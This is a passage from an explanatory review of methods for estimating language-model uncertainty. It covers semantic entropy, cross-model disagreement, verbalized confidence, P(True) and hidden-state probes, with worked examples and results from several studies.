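Calibration is also hard to measure for free text, because checking whether a model gives the correct answer the right probability would require adding up the probabilities of every possible way to phrase it. Kuhn and colleagues therefore evaluate scores by AUROC, which only requires the scores to rank answers.

Some questions have several right answers with different meanings. If someone asks for a prime number below ten and the model gives 2, 3, 5 and 7 a probability of 0.25 each, every answer is right. The entropy is still 1.39 nats, and grouping answers by meaning does not lower it.

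### Semantic entropy, step by step

Semantic entropy is the entropy over the meanings of answers. Kuhn and colleagues introduced it in 2023. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues refined it and tested it more widely in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024).

The procedure starts by asking the model the same question several times, usually ten, with random sampling. A low temperature produces nearly identical answers, while a high one produces more mistakes. Kuhn and colleagues got the best results on TriviaQA at 0.5. Farquhar and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 1 and found that the details of sampling made little difference. They generated one more answer at 0.1 and treated it as the model's reply when they checked accuracy.

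A second model then compares the answers in pairs. It treats two answers as having the same meaning only if each entails the other, meaning that if either is true, the other must be too. The comparison includes the question, because "Paris" on its own entails nothing. Kuhn and colleagues used DeBERTa, a model with 1.5 billion parameters that classifies pairs of texts as entailment, contradiction or neither. Checked against 300 answers they labelled by hand, its judgments were right 92.7% of the time on TriviaQA and 95.5% on CoQA. Farquhar and colleagues used GPT-3.5 for this step.

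These comparisons determine the clusters. The first answer starts a cluster, and each later answer joins an existing cluster if it means the same as that cluster's first member, or starts a new one if it matches none. Ten answers need at most 45 comparisons, and far fewer if most of them agree.

The last step adds up the probabilities of the answers in each cluster $c$ and computes the entropy over clusters:

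$$p(c \mid x) = \sum_{s \in c} p(s \mid x), \qquad SE(x) = -\sum_{c} p(c \mid x) \log p(c \mid x)$$

Farquhar and colleagues normalize each answer's probability for length. The cluster totals can then exceed one, so they rescale them to add up to one. If the provider returns only text, the share of answers in each cluster can replace the cluster's probability. Farquhar and colleagues call this version discrete semantic entropy and found that it worked about as well.

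Suppose ten sampled answers split 6, 3 and 1 over three meanings. The discrete semantic entropy is

$$-(0.6 \ln 0.6 + 0.3 \ln 0.3 + 0.1 \ln 0.1) \approx 0.90$$

If all ten answers were worded differently and each counted separately, the entropy would be $\ln 10$, or about 2.30, the highest value that ten samples can give. Ten samples can also miss an alternative. An answer that the model gives 10% of the time has a 35% chance of not appearing among them.

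To score one particular answer instead of the question, a system can use the share of that answer's cluster, here 0.6, 0.3 or 0.1.

### What the experiments found

Kuhn and colleagues tested OPT base models with up to 30 billion parameters on about 8,000 questions each from TriviaQA and CoQA. For the largest model, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 83% on TriviaQA and 77% on CoQA, higher than entropy over wordings with or without length normalization. Its advantage grew with the number of samples. On TriviaQA, the ten sampled answers contained an average of 1.9 distinct meanings when the model was right and 3.9 when it was wrong. Counting the distinct meanings gave an AUROC of 79% on TriviaQA but only 66% on CoQA.

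Farquhar and colleagues moved to chat models and full-sentence answers. They tested six Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral models on 400 questions from each of five datasets, covering trivia, general knowledge, biology, Google searches and mathematical word problems. Semantic entropy averaged an AUROC of 79.0% over the 30 combinations of model and dataset, compared with 69.1% for entropy over wordings, 69.8% for P(True) and 68.7% for a classifier trained on hidden states. Semantic entropy performed similarly in all three model families.

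They also extended the method to paragraphs. GPT-4 wrote biographies of 21 people who had Wikipedia pages but little other coverage online, and a program split the text into 150 factual claims. A language model then wrote questions that each claim would answer, and GPT-4 answered each question three more times. Resampling each sentence would not have worked, because one version might describe the person's family and another their career. They computed the semantic entropy of the new answers together with the original claim, then averaged it over the questions. This average identified false claims better than P(True) or asking GPT-4 directly whether the claim was likely to be true.

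The method's weakest part is comparing meanings. Llama 2 70B was asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, and it answered "1998" once and "1 October 1998" twice. The full date entails the year but not the reverse, so the method put the answers in separate clusters and the model looked uncertain. The comparison may be less reliable for long answers. Duan and colleagues examined 120 questions whose answers averaged more than 20 tokens and judged 36.7% of the entailment predictions to be undesirable.

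In all ten cases from Nguyen and colleagues, the likelihood of the top answer had a higher AUROC than semantic entropy. However, their test may have favored likelihood. They marked an answer as right if it shared enough words with the reference, using a measure that penalizes extra words. A correct twenty-word sentence with a one-word reference scores about 0.1, well below their threshold of 0.3, so it would be marked wrong. Long answers also have low likelihoods, so likelihood could predict which answers were marked wrong without detecting real mistakes.

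Sampling ten answers also takes much more compute than generating one, so other researchers have trained probes to predict semantic entropy from the hidden states of a single run.

### Comparing answers without clusters

Several methods compare sampled answers without sorting them into groups. SelfCheckGPT scores each sentence of a reply separately, which suits long text. As Wang and Zhang (2026), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models*, describe one version, the model answers the question $M$ more times, and an entailment model estimates the probability that each new response $y_i$ contradicts sentence $o$:

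$$U(o) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} p(\text{contradiction} \mid y_i, o)$$

If a biography gives a birth year of 1947 and eight of ten new versions give other years, the score for that sentence is close to 0.8. This form of the method considers only entailment and contradiction, not the neutral category, so a new version that never mentions the birth year still gets a score, which may add noise.

Graph-based measures, several of them from Lin and colleagues' work on black-box methods, treat each answer as a point and connect every pair with a line. The line's weight is the similarity of the two answers, often the average probability of entailment in the two directions. The degree score is one minus the average weight, including each answer's similarity to itself. Another score uses the eigenvalues of a matrix built from the weights to give a count of distinct meanings that need not be a whole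 number. A third, eccentricity, measures how far the answers lie from their common center.

If similarity is 1 within a meaning and 0 between meanings, the ten answers that split 6, 3 and 1 produce a similarity table in which 46 of the 100 entries are 1. The degree score is then 0.54 and the eigenvalue score is exactly 3. In practice, similarities usually lie between 0 and 1, so "1998" and "1 October 1998" can count as partly similar instead of completely different, and the eigenvalue score need not be a whole number. Kernel language entropy uses such graded similarities to compute an entropy, and counts a neutral relation as half an entailment.

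### When a model repeats the same mistake

Ten identical answers have a semantic entropy of zero whether they are right or wrong. Farquhar and colleagues recognize this limit and claim to detect only confabulations, meaning answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. For example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib may give the right protein variant sometimes and a different one at other times. The method is not meant to detect misconceptions learned from the training data or systematic errors in reasoning.

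Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, propose asking other models the same question. Let $r_1, \dots, r_n$ be answers from the model under test, $q^{(i)}_1, \dots, q^{(i)}_n$ answers from the $i$-th of $m$ comparison models, and $s$ a measure of how similar two answers are in meaning. They define

$$\text{AU} = 1 - \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{k,j} s(r_k, r_j), \qquad \text{TU} = 1 - \frac{1}{m n^2}\sum_{i,k,j} s\big(r_k, q^{(i)}_j\big), \qquad \text{EU} = \text{TU} - \text{AU}$$

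AU, labelled aleatoric uncertainty in the paper, is the degree score for the model's own answers. EU, or epistemic uncertainty, is the additional disagreement with other models, and TU is the total. If a model gives the same wrong answer every time, its AU is 0. Suppose one of four comparison models also gives that answer, and the other three give answers with a similarity of 0.2 to it. The average similarity is then 0.4, so EU and TU are both 0.6, which exposes the error.

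Because EU is TU minus AU, the model's agreement with itself cancels out of TU, which is the model's average disagreement with the other models. EU can therefore be negative. If a model gives answer A 60% of the time and an unrelated answer B 40% of the time, while all the other models always give A, AU is 0.48 and TU is 0.40, so EU is −0.08. EU is therefore better understood as a practical score than as a strict measure of missing knowledge.

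The researchers tested five chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, each from a different developer, on ten tasks that included question answering, mathematics, translation and summarization. Hamidieh says in MIT News' *A better method for identifying overconfident large language models* that choosing models from different companies was the easiest way to get a varied but credible set and worked better than more complex approaches. To keep the comparison fair, the researchers calculated both measures from ten answers, using two from each of the five models for TU and all ten from one model for AU.

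Among the 5% of answers with the lowest AU, wrong answers had clearly higher EU than right ones, so disagreement between models detected some errors that the model made consistently. Averaged over the five models, TU had a higher AUROC than AU on all ten tasks. The largest gain was 15 points on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, the AUROC rose from 59% to 70% for GPT-4o and from 53% to 58% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is still close to guessing.

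Disagreement between models works best as a measure of uncertainty when a question has one right answer and many possible wrong ones. Models that answer correctly will agree, while those that answer incorrectly tend to make different mistakes. Summaries are harder, because two good summaries of the same article can differ widely. Epistemic uncertainty alone was worse than aleatoric uncertainty for deciding which answers to withhold on seven of the ten tasks, including summarization, although total uncertainty was better than either on all ten.

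The choice of comparison model also matters. With Mistral 7B as the model under test and a single comparison model, TU beat AU even when the comparison model was less than half Mistral's size, and the gain on TriviaQA was larger with bigger, more capable models. But a developer who can run a more capable model would often do better to return its answer, so the method makes most sense for models of similar ability.

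Hamidieh and colleagues warn that models with similar training data can agree on a wrong answer, which would make EU too low. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, TU improved only a little on AU. They attribute this to the many acceptable ways of answering the questions, but misconceptions shared by the models would have the same effect.

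## What happens when a model is asked how confident it is?

Instead of sampling, a user can ask the model how confident it is. Direct prompting adds a few tokens to the reply and works with any model that returns text. The stated confidence applies to the answer's meaning, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" don't split the probability between them. But the model generates the number as text, and the softmax formula doesn't tie that number to the probabilities the model assigned to the answer.

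### Ways of asking

The table shows the main forms, with invented replies to the question of which city hosted the 1904 Summer Olympics (St. Louis).

| Form | What the prompt asks for | Example reply | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single number | The best guess and the probability that it is right | St. Louis, 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Reasoning first | An explanation, then the answer and a number | Paris had the 1900 Games and London the 1908 Games, so 1904 was probably the American one. St. Louis, 0.90 | 0.90 |
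| Several candidates | The three best guesses, with a probability for each | St. Louis 0.75, Chicago 0.15, London 0.05 | 0.75 |
| Full distribution | Probabilities for all options, adding up to 1 | St. Louis 0.75, Chicago 0.12, London 0.05, none of the above 0.08 | 0.75 |
| Words | A phrase from a fixed list | St. Louis, likely | The number assigned to "likely" |
| P(True) | Whether the proposed answer "St. Louis" is true or false | True | The probability of the token "True", such as 0.88 |

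The model can give its confidence in the same reply as the answer or in a second message. In *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023) tested having the model reason first and rate its confidence in each step, then multiplying the ratings to get the score. Ten steps rated 0.95 each give a score of 0.60. They also tried asking about the answer in a fresh chat, on the theory that people spot other people's errors more easily than their own.

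Asking a model for several candidate answers borrows an idea from psychology, where considering the opposite view reduces people's overconfidence. A "none of the above" option matters when the right answer may be missing from the model's candidates. Without that option, the model has to divide all the probability among its candidates even if they are all wrong.

When a model expresses its confidence in words, those words must be converted into numbers. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) used the probabilities that 123 people assigned to each phrase in a social media survey. It also tried assigning each phrase the model's actual accuracy when it used that phrase, which requires labelled answers.

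P(True) is the only form in the table that also needs token probabilities, unless the user asks many times and counts the replies.

### An early disagreement

Two papers from 2023 seemed to reach opposite conclusions about stated confidence. Tian and colleagues tested ChatGPT, GPT-4, Claude 1, Claude 2 and Llama 2 70B Chat on 1,000 questions from TriviaQA, 1,000 from SciQ and 817 from TruthfulQA. They concluded that these chat models could usually state confidence that was better calibrated than their own probabilities. The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE) for ChatGPT.

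| Source of the score | TriviaQA | SciQ | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of ten sampled answers | 0.140 | 0.256 | 0.451 |
| P(True), estimated by sampling | 0.164 | 0.312 | 0.470 |
| One number, in the same reply | 0.068 | 0.234 | 0.389 |
| One number, in a second message | 0.131 | 0.340 | 0.431 |
| Reasoning first, number in a second message | 0.110 | 0.323 | 0.419 |
| Four candidates, in the same reply | 0.054 | 0.065 | 0.203 |
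| Words, with the survey's values | 0.062 | 0.166 | 0.306 |
| Words, with values fitted to labelled answers | 0.058 | 0.064 | 0.125 |

The headline result comes from the comparison in the first row, which does not include token probabilities because they were unavailable for many of the models. The researchers instead sampled ten answers and used the share that agreed with the most common one. For the Claude models, they kept the default sampling setting, which drops the least likely tokens and so tends to inflate that share.

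Asking the model for a single number gave a lower ECE than the sampled-share baseline in 12 of the 15 combinations of model and dataset, and asking for four candidate answers did so in 14. The ranking of answers improved much less. Tian and colleagues measured ranking by the accuracy of the answers that remain as a system withholds its least confident ones, and here the single number beat the baseline in only eight of the 15 cases.

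Xiong and colleagues were far more pessimistic. They tested GPT-3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Vicuna and Llama 2 on eight datasets covering arithmetic, common sense, symbolic puzzles, law and ethics. When they simply asked for an answer and a confidence score, average ECE ranged from 0.18 for GPT-4 to 0.52 for GPT-3. Average AUROC was 62.7% for GPT-4 and between 51% and 57% for the others, so the confidence scores hardly separated right answers from wrong ones. Most of the scores were multiples of five between 80% and 100%.

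Both results can hold, partly because Tian and colleagues asked whether stated confidence beats another score from the same model, while Xiong and colleagues asked whether it is good enough to rely on. On TruthfulQA, for example, ChatGPT's single stated number beat a score based on how often the same answer came up in repeated samples, but it was still badly overconfident.

The tasks also differed. Tian and colleagues used short factual questions and warned that their findings might not extend to reasoning. In the other study, GPT-3.5 had an ECE of 0.66 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, when it answered without showing any work. Asking it to reason first cut the ECE to 0.10, because accuracy rose to match its high confidence. But AUROC fell from 65% to 55%, so its stated confidence was no better at separating correct answers from wrong ones. With reasoning, GPT-4 solved 93.6%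 of the problems and stated 100% confidence in every answer, which gave it an ECE of 0.064 but no discrimination between correct and wrong answers.

Yang, Tsai and Yamada (2024), in *On Verbalized Confidence Scores for LLMs*, attributed the disagreement to the prompts. They compared 17 prompts on 11 models and 10 datasets, varying features such as the scale (a percentage, a decimal or one of five grades). Reliability depended strongly on the wording, and some prompts produced well-calibrated scores. A constant score can be perfectly calibrated, so they also counted how many distinct values a model used and checked whether its confidence changed with the dataset's difficulty.

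Differences in prompts explain part of the disagreement, since asking for several candidate answers helped in both 2023 studies. The task matters too, because the plainest prompts in the two papers were nearly the same, yet ChatGPT's results with them ranged from good on trivia to very poor on arithmetic. The absolute errors are hard to compare because Tian and colleagues describe their ECE as an average of squared gaps, which makes a given gap look smaller.

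*What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) used real token probabilities and found the opposite of the main 2023 result. It tested post-trained models on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options, and they answered only 16% to 29% of the questions correctly. Their stated confidence was on average 60 to 78 percentage points above their accuracy, and 25 to 60 points above their token probabilities. For Gemma 3 4B, the ECE was 0.50 for token probabilities and 0.78 for stated confidence. The gap was widest where the model was most uncertain, with its probability spread over many options. In the medical test described earlier, however, the stated probabilities of GPT-6 Sol, a much stronger model, ranked answers better than its token probabilities did.

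Small models sometimes fail to state a usable number. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* therefore counted only prompts for which at least 80% of replies contained a readable confidence. Yang, Tsai and Yamada left out the Falcon and Mistral families because they had trouble getting those models to answer in the right format.

### Same question, different answer

A good confidence score should stay the same under irrelevant rewording and change when the answer changes. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (Xia, Ulmer and colleagues, 2026) tested ten confidence methods for both properties, using 11 models and four sets of factual questions.

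To test robustness, they used ten wordings of the instruction to answer, kept the answers that meant the same, and measured how much the confidence varied. Stated confidence was among the steadiest scores. Its standard deviation across wordings averaged about one percentage point on SciQ and two on PopQA, a set of factual questions that includes many obscure subjects. This is compatible with the findings of Yang, Tsai and Yamada, who varied the request for confidence, while this test reworded the request for an answer ("answer the question" or "provide an answer to the question").

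To measure the second property, sensitivity, the researchers sampled ten answers to each question and grouped them by meaning. They compared the confidence gap between the most and least common meanings with the gap among answers that meant the same. A sensitivity of zero indicates that confidence differs no more between answers with different meanings than between answers with the same meaning.

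| Score | Sensitivity, SciQ | Sensitivity, PopQA | AUROC (%), SciQ | AUROC (%), PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.03 | 0.07 | 64 | 66 |
| P(True) | 0.18 | 0.25 | 73 | 80 |
| Sequence likelihood | 0.17 | 0.20 | 68 | 84 |

Stated confidence barely changed when the answer did, which suggests that it depends mostly on the question. In a simulation by Xia, Ulmer and colleagues, even a score based only on how hard each question was reached an AUROC of 83%, but it could not be used to choose between two answers to the same question.

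Rounding may explain part of the difference from P(True). If a model mostly states 90% or 95%, a small change in its confidence will often leave the stated number the same, while the probability of a token can take any value between 0 and 1.

### Checking an answer with P(True)

Phalod (2026), in *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, examined when P(True) is worth the second pass it requires. He computed the score from the logits of the next token:

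$$P(\text{True}) = \frac{\exp(\ell_T)}{\exp(\ell_T) + \exp(\ell_F)}$$

Here $\ell_T$ combines the logits of the different spellings of "True", such as those with capitals or a leading space, and $\ell_F$ does the same for "False". The calculation ignores the probability of any other token.

Phalod tested five open models with 1.1 to 8 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions from ARC-Challenge and TruthfulQA. He took the option whose text had the highest average log-probability per token as the model's answer, rather than having the model pick a letter. He then asked the model whether that answer was correct, which gives P(True). He compared P(True) with two scores that need no second pass, one based on the average log-probability of an option's tokens and the other on their sum. The table gives AUROCs in percent.

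| Model | ARC: average likelihood | ARC: summed likelihood | ARC: P(True) | TruthfulQA: average likelihood | TruthfulQA: summed likelihood | TruthfulQA: P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 55.5 | 75.3 | 88.6 | 59.3 | 74.2 | 66.7 |
| Phi-2 | 54.7 | 69.3 | 75.9 | 59.0 | 65.9 | 60.8 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 55.7 | 69.3 | 76.5 | 61.1 | 63.4 | 54.8 |
| TinyLlama 1.1B | 48.4 | 53.7 | 52.5 | 56.2 | 50.3 | 36.3 |
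| DeepSeek-R1 Distill 8B | 51.1 | 53.3 | 46.3 | 61.4 | 57.8 | 49.4 |

On the science questions, P(True) helped three models considerably. On TruthfulQA, it did worse than summed likelihood for all five models, and TinyLlama was more likely to mark its wrong answers as true than its right ones. One possible explanation is that TruthfulQA tests for common misconceptions, and a model that has learned one will probably confirm it when asked. Phalod cautions that the two datasets differ in too many ways to show that this is the cause.

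The large gains on ARC-Challenge may overstate how well these models catch their own errors. Choosing answers by average likelihood gave Qwen2.5 7B an accuracy of only 60%, so the second pass may partly have corrected a poor method of choosing. TinyLlama and DeepSeek got about 28% right, close to guessing among four options, which leaves little for any score to detect. Choosing by summed likelihood can also produce different answers, so the AUROC for that score is measured on a somewhat different set of mistakes.

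Rewording the verification prompt as an audit changed AUROC by at most 2.6 points on ARC-Challenge, but on TruthfulQA it raised Qwen2.5 1.5B's AUROC from 54.8% to 62.0%.

### Questions with more than one right answer

A single confidence score cannot show whether a model is unsure because the question is ambiguous or because the model lacks knowledge. In *Verbalizing LLM's Higher-order Uncertainty via Imprecise Probabilities*, Yang, Muandet and colleagues (2026) wrote separate prompts for the two cases.

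With the first prompt, the model states the most it would pay for a ticket that returns one dollar if a given answer is correct, taking into account different readings of the question. A program repeats the request until the prices for all the answers add up to one dollar. The entropy of these prices measures ambiguity.

The second prompt asks for a lower and an upper probability for each answer, to measure what the model does not know. With a lower probability $\underline{p}(y)$ for each answer $y$, the uncertainty over the whole set is at most

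$$1 - \sum_{y} \underline{p}(y)$$

and the researchers use this bound as the score. If two answers each get the interval 0.45 to 0.55, the score is 0.10, and the model is fairly sure that the chances are even. If each gets 0 to 1, the score is 1. Both cases would give the same entropy if the model had to state 0.5 for each answer.

With a third prompt, the model rates how possible each answer is and how possible it is that the right answer is not on the list. The ratings do not have to add up to one, so including "none of the above" does not force the other ratings down. The score is the second-highest rating divided by the highest. For example, ratings of 1.0 for St. Louis, 0.3 for Chicago and 0.2 for an unlisted city give a score of 0.3.

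To test whether the prompts separate the two kinds of uncertainty, the researchers had GPT-5 mini infer a rule for scrambling words from examples. They made the task ambiguous by putting random letters in lower case. As this noise increased, the single number and the betting prices both showed more uncertainty, while the intervals stayed about the same width. When the model saw more examples, its errors fell and the intervals narrowed, but the single number still showed high uncertainty.

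The next tests used samples of 200 real questions, with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The betting prices were best at separating ambiguous questions from clear ones. Asking the model directly for the probability that a question was ambiguous worked poorly on one of the two datasets. On clear questions, the interval prompt had little advantage over asking for a single number in detecting wrong answers. For GPT-5, its AUROC ranged from 77% to 86% over three datasets, against 76% to 86% for the single number. The gain was larger for Gemini, at 71% to 79% against 67% to 73%.

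These prompts work only if the list of candidates is good. For an open question, the model first has to write that list, and an interpretation it leaves out cannot affect the score.

### Where the number comes from

A model could base its stated confidence on an internal signal about its answer, or it could copy how people express confidence. Xiong and colleagues suspected imitation, because models' preference for round numbers above 80% resembles patterns that other researchers had found in training text. There is also evidence of an internal signal from experiments on hidden states.

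Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, looked for the point where the confidence signal forms. They worked mainly with Gemma 3 27B on TriviaQA. The prompt contained a question, the model's answer, a line break and then a request for a confidence rating. A language model processes text in order, so the hidden state at the line break cannot depend on the request that follows it. If that state already determines the confidence, the model must have assessed the answer before processing the request.

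Several interventions pointed to the line break:

- Adding a "high confidence" direction to its hidden state raised the rating, and adding the opposite direction lowered it. The same change one token later had no effect.
- After the researchers blanked out the answer, the rating fell to the lowest class. Restoring the original hidden state at the line break brought it partly back.
- Copying in the hidden state from a low-confidence question lowered the rating, even though the question and answer stayed the same.

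Another experiment cut the connections that carry information from one position in the text to another. With a short prompt, cutting the final position's connections to the question and answer changed about 10% of the ratings, no more than a control did. Cutting its connection to the line break after the answer changed about 21%. The model therefore seems to store an assessment just after the answer and retrieve it later, but it may also use other routes, since most ratings didn't change.

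The stored signal contained information beyond the token probabilities. Six measures based on those probabilities together explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while the hidden state at the line break explained 38%. Even so, the stated rating was worse at distinguishing correct from incorrect answers, with an AUROC of 71%, compared with 75% for the answer's average log-probability.

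Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, investigated why stated confidence differs from accuracy. They trained one probe to predict how often a model would solve a question over 50 attempts, and another to predict the confidence it would state. In the base model Qwen2.5 7B, the first probe's output correlated at 0.80 with actual accuracy, so the hidden states contained information about errors. But the two probes relied on almost perpendicular directions, with a cosine similarity below 0.04.

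They conclude that the model has the relevant information but fails to use it when stating a number. The geometry alone is weaker evidence than it sounds, because random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are also nearly perpendicular, and two perpendicular readouts can still rise and fall together if activity along them is correlated.

A second comparison found that the alignment between the directions for confidence and accuracy depends on the prompt. When the model only rated its chance of solving a problem, the two directions were weakly aligned, with a similarity of up to 0.26. When the prompt asked for both a rating and a solution, the similarity fell as low as −0.63, which Miao and Ungar call reasoning contamination. But their prompt asked for the rating before the solution, and they read the hidden states before the model had written anything, so the result does not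 show that written reasoning worsens a confidence rating given afterwards.

They could also change the stated confidence directly. Adding a confidence direction to the hidden states of Llama 3.1 8B raised its average confidence on mathematics problems from 45% to 86%, and subtracting the direction lowered it to 18%. Using the accuracy probe to set the size of the adjustment for each question reduced the ECE of Mistral 7B from 0.35 to 0.03, but this method requires the model's weights and questions with known answers.

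Kumaran and colleagues studied models' confidence in answers they had already given, while Miao and Ungar studied predictions about problems not yet solved, in models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Together, the two studies suggest that stated confidence draws on an internal assessment but is poorly calibrated. Learned habits of speech probably explain much of the miscalibration, including the clustering of values near the top of the scale.

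### Combining stated confidence with sampling

Sampling adds information that a single stated number lacks, namely whether the model would give the same answer again. The simplest combination is a weighted vote. For answers $y_1, \dots, y_M$ with stated confidences $c_1, \dots, c_M$, Xiong and colleagues score an answer $y$ as

$$C(y) = \frac{\sum_{i:\, y_i = y} c_i}{\sum_{i} c_i}$$

Suppose a model is asked the same question five times. Three replies are St. Louis, with confidences of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.8, and two are Chicago, with 0.8 and 0.6. Weighting each vote by its stated confidence gives St. Louis a score of 2.6/4.0, or 0.65, compared with 0.60 in an unweighted vote. Halving every confidence would leave the score unchanged, so it does no harm if the model exaggerates them all by the same factor. But if all five replies agree, the score is 1 even if every stated confidence is 0.3. In a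 test with GPT-4, this weighting ranked answers better than an unweighted vote on five of six datasets, but did so much worse on GSM8K that the two methods' averages were equal.

They also describe a method that uses only the order of the candidates in each reply, not the stated numbers. It estimates the probabilities that best explain which answers the model tends to list ahead of others.

In *SteerConf*, Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2025) have the model answer each question five times, under a different instruction each time, from very cautious to very confident. *Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)* (2026) reproduces the wording. The cautious prompt warns against giving a wrong answer with high confidence, and the confident one warns against giving a right answer with low confidence. The very cautious and very confident versions also tell the model to rate almost everything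 low or high, respectively.

SteerConf multiplies three quantities:

$$c = \mu \cdot \kappa_{\text{ans}} \cdot \frac{1}{1 + \sigma/\mu}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average stated confidence, $\kappa_{\text{ans}}$ is the share of the most common answer, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the five confidences. The idea is that a model's confidence in a well-grounded answer will stay high even when prompts push it lower. If the five values are 0.50, 0.70, 0.80, 0.90 and 0.95, the average is 0.77 and the standard deviation is 0.16. If four of the five answers agree, the score is 0.77 × 0.80 × 0.83, or about 0.51.

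Neither of the last two factors can exceed one, so the method can only lower the average confidence. This helps calibrate an overconfident model but can make calibration worse for others. When Miao and Ungar applied SteerConf to mathematics problems, ECE fell from 0.36 to 0.20 for Qwen2.5 7B but rose from 0.15 to 0.46 for Llama 3.1 8B.

DiNCo also has the model rate competing answers. Yang, Muandet and colleagues describe it as an extension of the true-or-false question that adds distractors and normalization. Suppose a model gives "True" a probability of 0.9 for St. Louis, 0.6 for Chicago and 0.3 for London, each in a separate query. Only one of these answers can be right, so the probabilities should add up to at most 1, but they add up to 1.8 because the model agrees too readily. Dividing by the total lowers St. Louis to 0.5.

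Normalization of this kind understates the model's confidence when two candidates mean the same thing. Adding "Saint Louis, Missouri" at 0.9 would cut the score for St. Louis to 0.33, even though the model is just as sure of the city. Clustered self-assessment avoids this by grouping the sampled answers by meaning, as semantic entropy does, and then asking the model to rate each group once. However, sampling the answers, comparing them and rating each group uses up most of the computation that simply asking the model would save.

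## What does extra training add to prompting?

A language model's hidden states often contain information about its errors that its stated confidence doesn't reflect. Developers can use this information by training a separate classifier to turn the hidden states into a confidence score, or by training the model itself to state its confidence more accurately.

### Building a probe

A probe is a small classifier of this kind, and training one usually takes a set of questions with known answers. The model answers each question, a grader marks the answer right or wrong, and a program saves the hidden state at one layer and one token, often the last token of the answer. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Manifold*, use a common design, logistic regression:

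$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w^\top h + b)}}$$

Here $h$ is the hidden state, $w$ holds one weight for each number in $h$, and $b$ is a constant. Training sets $w$ and $b$ to minimize log loss on the marked answers and leaves the language model unchanged. Scoring a new answer then requires one weighted sum, which takes almost no computation.

Kadavath and colleagues used a similar method to train P(IK), which predicts, before a model answers a question, whether it will be right. They sampled 30 answers to each trivia question. If 20 were right, the training set included 20 copies of the question labelled "I know" and 10 labelled "I don't know", so a prediction of two thirds gave the lowest log loss on those copies. The researchers fine-tuned the whole model along with the new output, so P(IK) is not strictly a probe.

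The table shows how well P(IK) carried over to other tasks for the largest model. One version was trained only on trivia, and the other was also trained on arithmetic, story completion and programming. Neither was trained on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

| Test task | AUROC (%), trivia only | AUROC (%), four tasks | Brier, trivia only | Brier, four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 86.4 | 87.3 | 0.151 | 0.145 |
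| Arithmetic | 92.8 | 98.7 | 0.194 | 0.042 |
| Story completion | 60.6 | 85.3 | 0.431 | 0.108 |
| Programming | 68.7 | 88.1 | 0.164 | 0.109 |
| GSM8K | 62.4 | 75.2 | 0.200 | 0.121 |

Ranking carried over to new tasks better than calibration did. On arithmetic, the version trained only on trivia ranked questions very well, but its Brier score was more than four times that of the other version. On story completion, the trivia-only version gave nearly every question a low score, and its Brier score was far worse than the 0.25 it would have got by always answering 0.5.

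P(IK) also responded to information that was absent from its training. It was 18% for an obscure question about which state set up a rodeo hall of fame in 2013, and rose to 78% when the researchers put a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question.

### Do probes need labels, and do they transfer?

Cho and colleagues tested probes on 11 models with 124 million to 14 billion parameters. They trained the probes to tell right answers from wrong ones, using questions and answers from TruthfulQA, a dataset about common misconceptions. AUROCs ranged from 80% for the smallest GPT-2 model to 97% for Llama 3.2 3B. Features of the hidden states computed without labels reached only 51% to 62%.

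Contrast-consistent search, which needs no labels, did much better than that comparison suggests. It looks for a direction in the hidden states that gives opposite scores to contrasting answers. It reached 80% for Qwen2 7B and 85% for Mistral 7B, compared with 94% and 92% for the supervised probes, but was close to guessing on the smallest GPT-2 model.

A probe may not need many labels either. Cho and colleagues averaged the hidden states of right answers and, separately, those of wrong answers, then scored each new answer by which average it was closer to. This did about as well as logistic regression. On the smallest GPT-2 model, 25 labelled examples gave an AUROC of 69%, about 90% of the AUROC from the full dataset.

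The probes' advantage over P(True) depended on the questions. For Qwen2 7B on TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, P(True) had an AUROC of 64%, 30 points below the probe. On three more ordinary datasets, P(True) reached 93% to 95%, about the same as the scores based on hidden states. Hidden states therefore seem to help most on questions about misconceptions.

These results may overstate how well a probe would work in a deployed system, because the models were processing answers from a dataset rather than their own. On model-written answers, the hidden-state classifier that Farquhar and colleagues tested had an average AUROC ten points below that of semantic entropy.

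Transfer to other datasets is a bigger problem. Probes trained only on TruthfulQA had average AUROCs of 39% to 66% on three other datasets. On HaluEval, a set of invented and genuine answers, they scored 18% to 47%, where guessing would score 50%, although a new probe trained on HaluEval reached 99%. Each dataset therefore contained a usable signal, but the two directions were almost perpendicular, so the probes trained on TruthfulQA missed the signal in HaluEval. Training on several datasets at once raised the average AUROC on a held-out dataset to between 73% and 91% for the five chat models, but barely improved it for the three GPT-2 models.

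Changing what the probe predicts can also help with transfer. The linear probes in *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) predict semantic entropy instead of correctness, so training them doesn't require answers marked right or wrong. They detected hallucinations on new tasks better than probes trained on correctness, and some of the signal was present before the model had generated any text. But as Cho and colleagues point out, the probes measure uncertainty and not correctness, so like semantic entropy, they miss mistakes that the model repeats every time.

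### A thousand graded answers

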